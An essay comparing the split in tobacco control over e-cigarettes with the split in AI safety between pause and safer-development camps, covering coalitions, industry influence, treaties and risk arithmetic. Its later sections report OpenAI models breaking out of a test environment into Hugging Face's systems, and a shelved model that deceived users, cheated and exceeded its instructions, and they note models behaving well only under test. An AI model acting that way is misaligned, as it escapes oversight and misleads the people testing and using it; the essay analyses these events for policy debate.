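Warner and Douglas then tried to write a programme that both camps could support. Their paper in *Health Affairs*, written with two co-authors, repeated the past presidents' proposals on adult-only shops and taxes. It also called for curbs on advertising and limits on flavours short of a full ban. Most of these measures would have given the abstinence camp something it wanted.

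Warner told Filter that there had been "much less reaction to the paper than we'd hoped". A trade group for vape makers thought the limits on shops went too far. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the Truth Initiative and two other groups opposed to vaping did not answer Filter's questions about the paper. Their silence is weak evidence that they would not talk to Warner, because Filter's publisher has taken money from Philip Morris and such groups avoid contact with the industry. But Warner and Douglas, who had worked for years with some of the groups' leaders, had no more success with them.

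Douglas also planned an independent forum at the University of Michigan where experts could discuss nicotine policy. In October 2023 he instead became head of the foundation Philip Morris had set up, which surprised some of his allies, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Debate Over Vaping Might Derail the War on Tobacco* (2023). Although he ended the company's payments, he could no longer bring the camps together, because one of them would not deal with his employer.

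Neither effort produced a joint campaign. In late 2025 Cummings was still saying that an open debate had yet to happen.

### What held the British coalition together

British researchers quarrelled as bitterly as Americans, but British organisations mostly stayed together. ASH supported Public Health England when it endorsed vapes in 2015. Fairchild, Bayer and Green point out in *The Real Reason Why E-Cigarettes Can't Help More American Smokers* that ASH's record of opposing cigarettes was beyond reproach, so nobody could easily dismiss it as a friend of the industry. McKee had been an active supporter of ASH and was "greatly dismayed" by its position. Others objected too, but they did not form a coalition that could compete with ASH.

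The British coalition probably held together partly because ASH never campaigned only on vapes. Health charities and medical bodies also campaigned together for plain cigarette packets, and an organisation with doubts about vapes had no reason to leave a coalition that was winning on cigarettes. ASH has since also asked for tighter limits on promoting vapes to children, which gives cautious members something they want.

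Another reason was that the same people sat on the official committees. Bauld chaired the group that wrote national guidance on harm reduction in 2013, according to her declaration of interests in Science Media Centre (2015). Arnott, Britton, Stimson and two more of the 53 were also members. They had agreed on a position before vaping became a public controversy, and their guidance gave health bodies an official policy to support. American charities had no comparable policy to unite around.

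Arnott and three of the 53 also sat on an 18-member working group that considered whether to license a nicotine inhaler from British American Tobacco. When Gornall asked the medicines regulator for the papers, it released one extract and blacked out nearly all of it. The group may have judged the product fairly, but people who already suspected a closed circle had no way to check.

Britain was also spared the JUUL craze, which in America alarmed groups that had once been open to harm reduction.

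### What the split cost

The movement could still win on matters that both camps cared about. At the Moscow meeting in 2014, four months after the rival letters, the parties unanimously adopted guidelines on tobacco tax, according to SEATCA's *COP6 final decisions available*. In Geneva in 2025, they also reached decisions on other subjects while harm reduction stalled. The movement's main loss was common advice on vapes, and this has hurt smokers, who have heard contradictory messages from people they might have trusted.

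The movement also suffered setbacks on subjects where the two camps agreed. In the email from Moscow, Koddermann also celebrated weaker texts on trade, tobacco farming and the companies' legal liability, so Philip Morris could evidently get its way against a united movement too. Nobody has measured how much work against cigarettes the quarrel displaced, though Capewell thought colleagues would have done better to spend their time fighting tobacco companies than one another.

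Stella Bialous, a tobacco policy researcher in San Francisco, told NPR that many researchers believe the companies planned the division. There is good evidence that Philip Morris wanted one. Tobacco Tactics' *Project Sunrise* records that in the 1990s, about a decade before vapes reached America, the company listed ways to weaken its opponents, including to "drive a wedge between various anti groups". It later used harm reduction to reach politicians. TBIJ's *Inside the strategy doc Philip Morris never meant you to see* (2024) describes a leaked plan from the company's Japanese business, which proposed identifying 100 members of parliament to approach on the subject.

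These documents show that Philip Morris hoped to divide the movement and wanted to use harm reduction politically, but they don't show that it started this dispute. People in the movement really do disagree about whether addiction matters without smoke, and small independent firms brought vapes to market before the cigarette companies took much interest. Fagerström recalled that people in public health were open and curious about vapes at first, and became suspicious after cigarette companies started buying vape businesses. If he is right, those purchases probably did more to split the movement than any secret plan.

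Tobacco companies made use of the dispute once it had begun. British American Tobacco issued a press release making many of the same arguments on the day the 53 signatories published their letter, and soon quoted them in its publicity. Its annual report for 2014 still described tobacco as "at the core of our business".

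## What the dispute can and cannot say about pausing AI

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, including by escaping human control. People who work on it fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they have split in a way that resembles the dispute over vaping. The pause camp wants companies to stop developing the most capable systems until someone can show that continuing is safe. The safer-development camp wants development to continue under stronger safeguards, and many of its members work in or with AI companies.

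### The pause camp

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training any model larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already in use. More than 30,000 people signed, but the companies carried on. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that the companies were caught in a "race to the bottom".

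Later proposals went further. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wanted companies to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 until developers knew how to make such systems safe and could keep them under democratic control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI, their research institute, describes a similar proposal in its *Summary*. It would ban superintelligence and let states use sanctions against anyone building it, or narrow military strikes if nothing else worked.

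In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right.

By late 2026 the campaign had spread well beyond AI researchers. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, climate groups and the Women's March among its partners for a protest on 20 October. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that protesters rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters that day, and Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports that hundreds marched in London a month later.

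### The safer-development camp

Dario Amodei left OpenAI with six colleagues and founded a rival company, Anthropic, in 2021. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he called AI an experiment and said Anthropic was trying to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it. Fortune (2025) reported that he hopes a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals compete to build safer systems.

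One participant in the online discussion *Selling out to AI companies is bad* gave reasons for safety researchers to take jobs at these companies, suggesting that they can warn governments, influence colleagues, affect how the companies use powerful systems and give part of their pay to charity. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 even though he thought the technology it was building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future, according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*.

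The two camps moved closer in 2026. In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80 percent of the code it was adding to its systems, and warned that AI might eventually design its successors without human help. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the company thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. Lawfare quotes the company's condition that other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner".

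In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Days later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of the signatories. He said "they don't want a pause", but wanted to be able to have one later. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

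By September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its work after the break-in. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the companies to agree immediately on a common pace.

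The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that the camps disagree more on "vibes and culture" than on substance (Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*). That is partly right, since many people in both camps would like AI development to slow down. But the pause camp wants companies to stop now, while most of the safer-development camp wants them to prepare to stop later if their rivals do too.

### Earlier comparisons with tobacco

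Several writers have compared AI with tobacco in other ways, but nobody seems to have compared this split with the one over vaping in any detail, so neither camp has had a chance to criticise the comparison made here.

The closest is Go Make Things' *AI and cigarettes*, a blog post about whether the Firefox browser should include AI features. Anil Dash, a technology writer, had argued that hundreds of millions of people already use AI and would benefit from less harmful tools. The post likens this to offering smokers "healthier cigarettes" and predicts that people who would never have tried AI will start. The worry is reasonable, but the post bases it on claims that vaping reversed the decline in smoking and might be worse than cigarettes. The evidence on American smoking rates and on toxicants in vapers' bodies suggests the opposite.

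Other writers favour harm reduction for people who use AI. Third Bit's *Cognitive Pollution* (2026) compares telling people not to use AI with preaching abstinence to teenagers. Harihareswara's *Generative AI Abstinence and Harm Reduction* (2025) describes avoiding most AI tools on ethical grounds and then wondering whether some could be acceptable. Dash's *indie AI takeover* (2026) recommends tools that small communities make for themselves. A user can switch from a worse chatbot to a better one, much as a smoker switches to a vape. But these writers are discussing which products a person should use, which is a different question from whether anyone should build superintelligence.

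Other writers compare how technology and tobacco companies influence research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) likened technology companies' funding of universities to the tobacco industry's. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, argues that AI companies could exploit gaps in the evidence to delay regulation, and quotes a former head of research at British American Tobacco who called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". In the vaping dispute, the abstinence camp could use that line against companies that want proof of harm before any restriction, and supporters of switching could use it against officials who want decades of data before recommending vapes.

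### Where the disputes are alike

Each dispute divides people who want to prevent the same harm, and the most bitter arguments in each are about working with the industry. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, responded to Carlsmith's new job with one word, "Sellout". K. Michael Cummings has faced similar suspicion from former allies for supporting vaping.

*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against working in AI companies on the grounds that methods for controlling AI also make it easier to sell, and that a company's reputation for safety helps it recruit idealistic people who then make its systems more powerful. Opponents of vapes similarly point out that light cigarettes reassured smokers who might otherwise have quit.

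In both disputes, one side says that people will use the product whatever campaigners want. Amodei has described the arrival of very powerful AI as "turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The argument is stronger for vapes, because a smoker's addiction does not depend on what a health charity says, while AI companies help make rapid progress inevitable by racing each other. *AI and cigarettes* is also right that smoking declined even though people once thought it never would.

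Money raises similar suspicions. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88 percent of the academics working on AI had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes an article on AI policy because five of its seventeen authors had company ties they did not disclose there. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* points out that Anthropic called for a collective pause less than a week after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

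But cigarette companies spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, while some AI companies emphasise the danger. Hiscott's cynical explanation is that these companies want regulators to rely on them as the only people who can deal with the danger. If so, they could have an interest in exaggerating some risks and playing down others, which makes it harder to guess which way their money would bias research.

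Each side also accuses the other of being unrealistic. In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, one commenter warned that burdensome rules would leave the most powerful AI to companies that ignore the law. Supporters of vaping similarly warn that bans would leave sales to the black market. The hostility has gone beyond words in AI too. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, PauseAI condemned all violence after an attack by someone who had reportedly posted in its public chat group.

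### What a safer system replaces

A vape can help a smoker because it replaces cigarettes. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so a safer version would not replace anything that is already killing people, and might only add another powerful system to the world.

The safer-development camp can reply that the more dangerous product is the one a careless rival would otherwise build, so a careful company does good by taking the lead from that rival. But the careful company also adds a competitor, which may make everyone hurry.

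Suppose that careless companies alone would run a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. A careful company joins them and has an even chance of getting to superintelligence first, and its version carries a 10 percent risk. If competition makes every version riskier by a factor of *k*, the overall risk is

*k* × (½ × 10% + ½ × 20%) = *k* × 15%

With *k* = 1, the careful company cuts the risk from 20 to 15 percent. If *k* is more than about 1.33, the company makes the world more dangerous than if it had never existed. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the risk near 100 percent whoever builds superintelligence, so to them it would hardly matter which company wins.

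Researchers can test vapes in randomised trials, but they can't test how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic. The evidence that rivals copy a careful company is mixed. Anthropic was the first to publish a policy tying development to safety, and other leading companies have made public commitments on risk assessment. But in February 2026, according to Live in the Future, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if its models outpaced its safety measures, and set non-binding goals instead. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes a critic, Heidy Khlaaf, who said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

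### Who takes the risk, and whether anyone can undo it

An adult who vapes mostly risks their own health, and much of the case for letting them do it is that they have a right to choose. A catastrophe caused by AI would also kill people who had never used it. Second-hand smoke similarly harms people who don't smoke, which led governments to ban smoking indoors. Amodei accepts part of this objection and told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about AI.

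The best reply is that a pause would also affect people who did not choose it. Amodei thinks AI could help to cure most cancers, so the closest parallel to a middle-aged smoker may be a patient who dies because a pause delayed a drug. This would be a serious harm if he is right. But most pause proposals cover only the most capable systems, and researchers could go on using the existing ones. Delaying cures is also much less bad than human extinction, so whether a pause is worth the delay depends on how likely extinction is.

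Vaping is also easier to test than superintelligence. A trial volunteer who felt ill could stop vaping, and a government can change a bad vaping rule, but nobody could correct a mistake with superintelligence if it killed everyone.

AI companies can reply that they test each model as they go, and that they learn from failures in weaker models how to make stronger ones safe. The Hugging Face break-in gives this some support, because Hugging Face contained the intrusion and OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved. However, the break-in happened during a test, so testing itself carried a risk. Hiscott also warns that laboratory tests leave out many of the conditions a model will face in the world. The machine tests used to rate light cigarettes had the same weakness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would mislead researchers even more.

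### A pause is not abstinence

The abstinence camp wants people to stop using nicotine permanently, whereas the pause camp mostly wants AI development to stop until it can continue safely. That demand is closer to the American rule that a company must prove a vape's value to public health before selling it. Calling pause advocates abstinent or prohibitionist would therefore misdescribe most of them.

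The safer-development camp can object that a temporary pause may become permanent if nobody can meet the condition for ending it. This has happened to some extent with vapes, since the US regulator has authorized very few of them. "Broad scientific consensus" could be an even harder condition to meet. In an online discussion of MIRI's treaty, *New report*, one participant answered the complaint that the treaty had no exit plan by saying that an international body could change the rules and that the rival plan had little more of an exit. That body would still need to know what evidence would justify ending the pause.

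The camps are closer on approval than the comparison with vaping suggests. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* (2026) reports that Amodei wants compulsory testing by outsiders and compares AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, which governments regulate for safety. But he was discussing a power to block deployment, while PauseAI wants to stop companies from training the models. A rule that applied only to releases would not have stopped OpenAI from building one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, a research prototype it never meant to release.

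### Rivals who do not stop

India could ban vapes on its own. The ban may have been unwise, but its effects on Indians' health do not depend much on vaping in Pakistan. By contrast, if one country paused AI and another built superintelligence, the country that paused would face the same danger as everyone else. PauseAI accepts this and still wants individual countries to act at once, but says they can't be expected to give up their advantage for long without a global agreement.

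Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. In that situation, a promise to slow down is worthless without penalties for breaking it. But a company that expects a race to end in catastrophe may prefer to slow down as long as its rivals do. It then mainly needs to trust that they are slowing down, and reliable inspections could be enough. Anthropic's conditional offer fits this second description, if the company means it. Governments could find out whether it does by building the inspection system and holding the company to its offer.

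A pause on AI might be easier to enforce than a ban on vapes in one respect, because only a few companies can build the most capable models. Australia's officials face thousands of small vape sellers and have failed to stop the illegal trade. But a single violation of a pause could matter more, since one hidden AI project could defeat the purpose of the whole agreement, while an illegal vape does a little harm to one person.

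Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they add that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. Darren Jones, a former British minister, called in September for a different kind of treaty, on the "safe and regulated development of superintelligence", according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. His treaty would control development without necessarily stopping it.

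### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

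Each camp could find support for its own position in this. The readings below are constructed from the camps' general arguments and are not statements by their members:

| What happened | Safer-development reading | Pause reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI found the problem after training the model | Researchers need a model in order to learn how it fails | The company had already built something it could not trust |
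| Its own staff judged the model | Safety staff inside a company can stop a release | The company set the standard and marked its own work |
| It cancelled the launch | Safety came before revenue | Development continued, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

The safer-development reading is right that people inside an AI company can stop a release, since people at OpenAI stopped this one. It is less clear that they put safety before revenue. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the assistant back, because customers would not want one that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The pause reading is right that the cancellation did not slow development for long. But the delay may still have been useful, since OpenAI may have fixed the faults before November.

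Outside researchers could help settle this by giving both models the same tests. If GPT-6.2 Astra deceived people much less often than the earlier model, that would be evidence that the delay made the product safer. If it deceived them about as often, OpenAI would have to explain why it met a standard the earlier model had failed. Neither result would show whether the next, more capable model would be safe, which is what the pause camp most wants to know.

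### What carries over

Nobody can infer which side is right about pausing AI from who was right about e-cigarettes, because the e-cigarette question depends on toxicants, quit rates and teenage smoking, none of which has a close counterpart in AI. A few narrower lessons do carry over.

The firmest lesson is that a safer product does good only if it replaces something worse. This is true by logic, so it applies to any product. Supporters of vaping have to show that smokers switch, and people who defend working at a careful AI company should have to show that the company makes its rivals safer or slower. So far, those defending AI work have arguments and a few examples, but nothing comparable to the trials of vapes.

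It is also fairly certain that outsiders need access to companies' test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws this lesson from the tobacco industry, whose internal findings came out mainly through lawsuits, and warns that openness alone is not enough because companies can still distort what the public believes. The vaping dispute also shows that independent researchers make mistakes. People should therefore check the work of both AI companies and their critics, rather than treat a researcher's employer as proof that a finding is true or false.

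A more tentative lesson is to agree in advance on what evidence would change the policy. Many people in the vaping dispute never did this, and a trial that impressed one camp often failed to address the other's worries. The AI camps have a better chance of agreeing, since most people in both accept that development should stop under some conditions and could resume under others. They could write down which test results would trigger a pause and which would end one. This would not settle disagreements about how much risk is acceptable, and the tests may not be good enough to support such a rule.

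The least certain lesson is about how to keep allies together. British health groups stayed in one coalition partly because they kept campaigning against cigarettes while they argued about vapes. The AI camps could likewise work together on inspections and outside testing, which a pause would need and which many people in AI companies now say they want. But Britain is only one country, and its coalition had other advantages, including decades of shared success against smoking. The AI camps have no comparable record.
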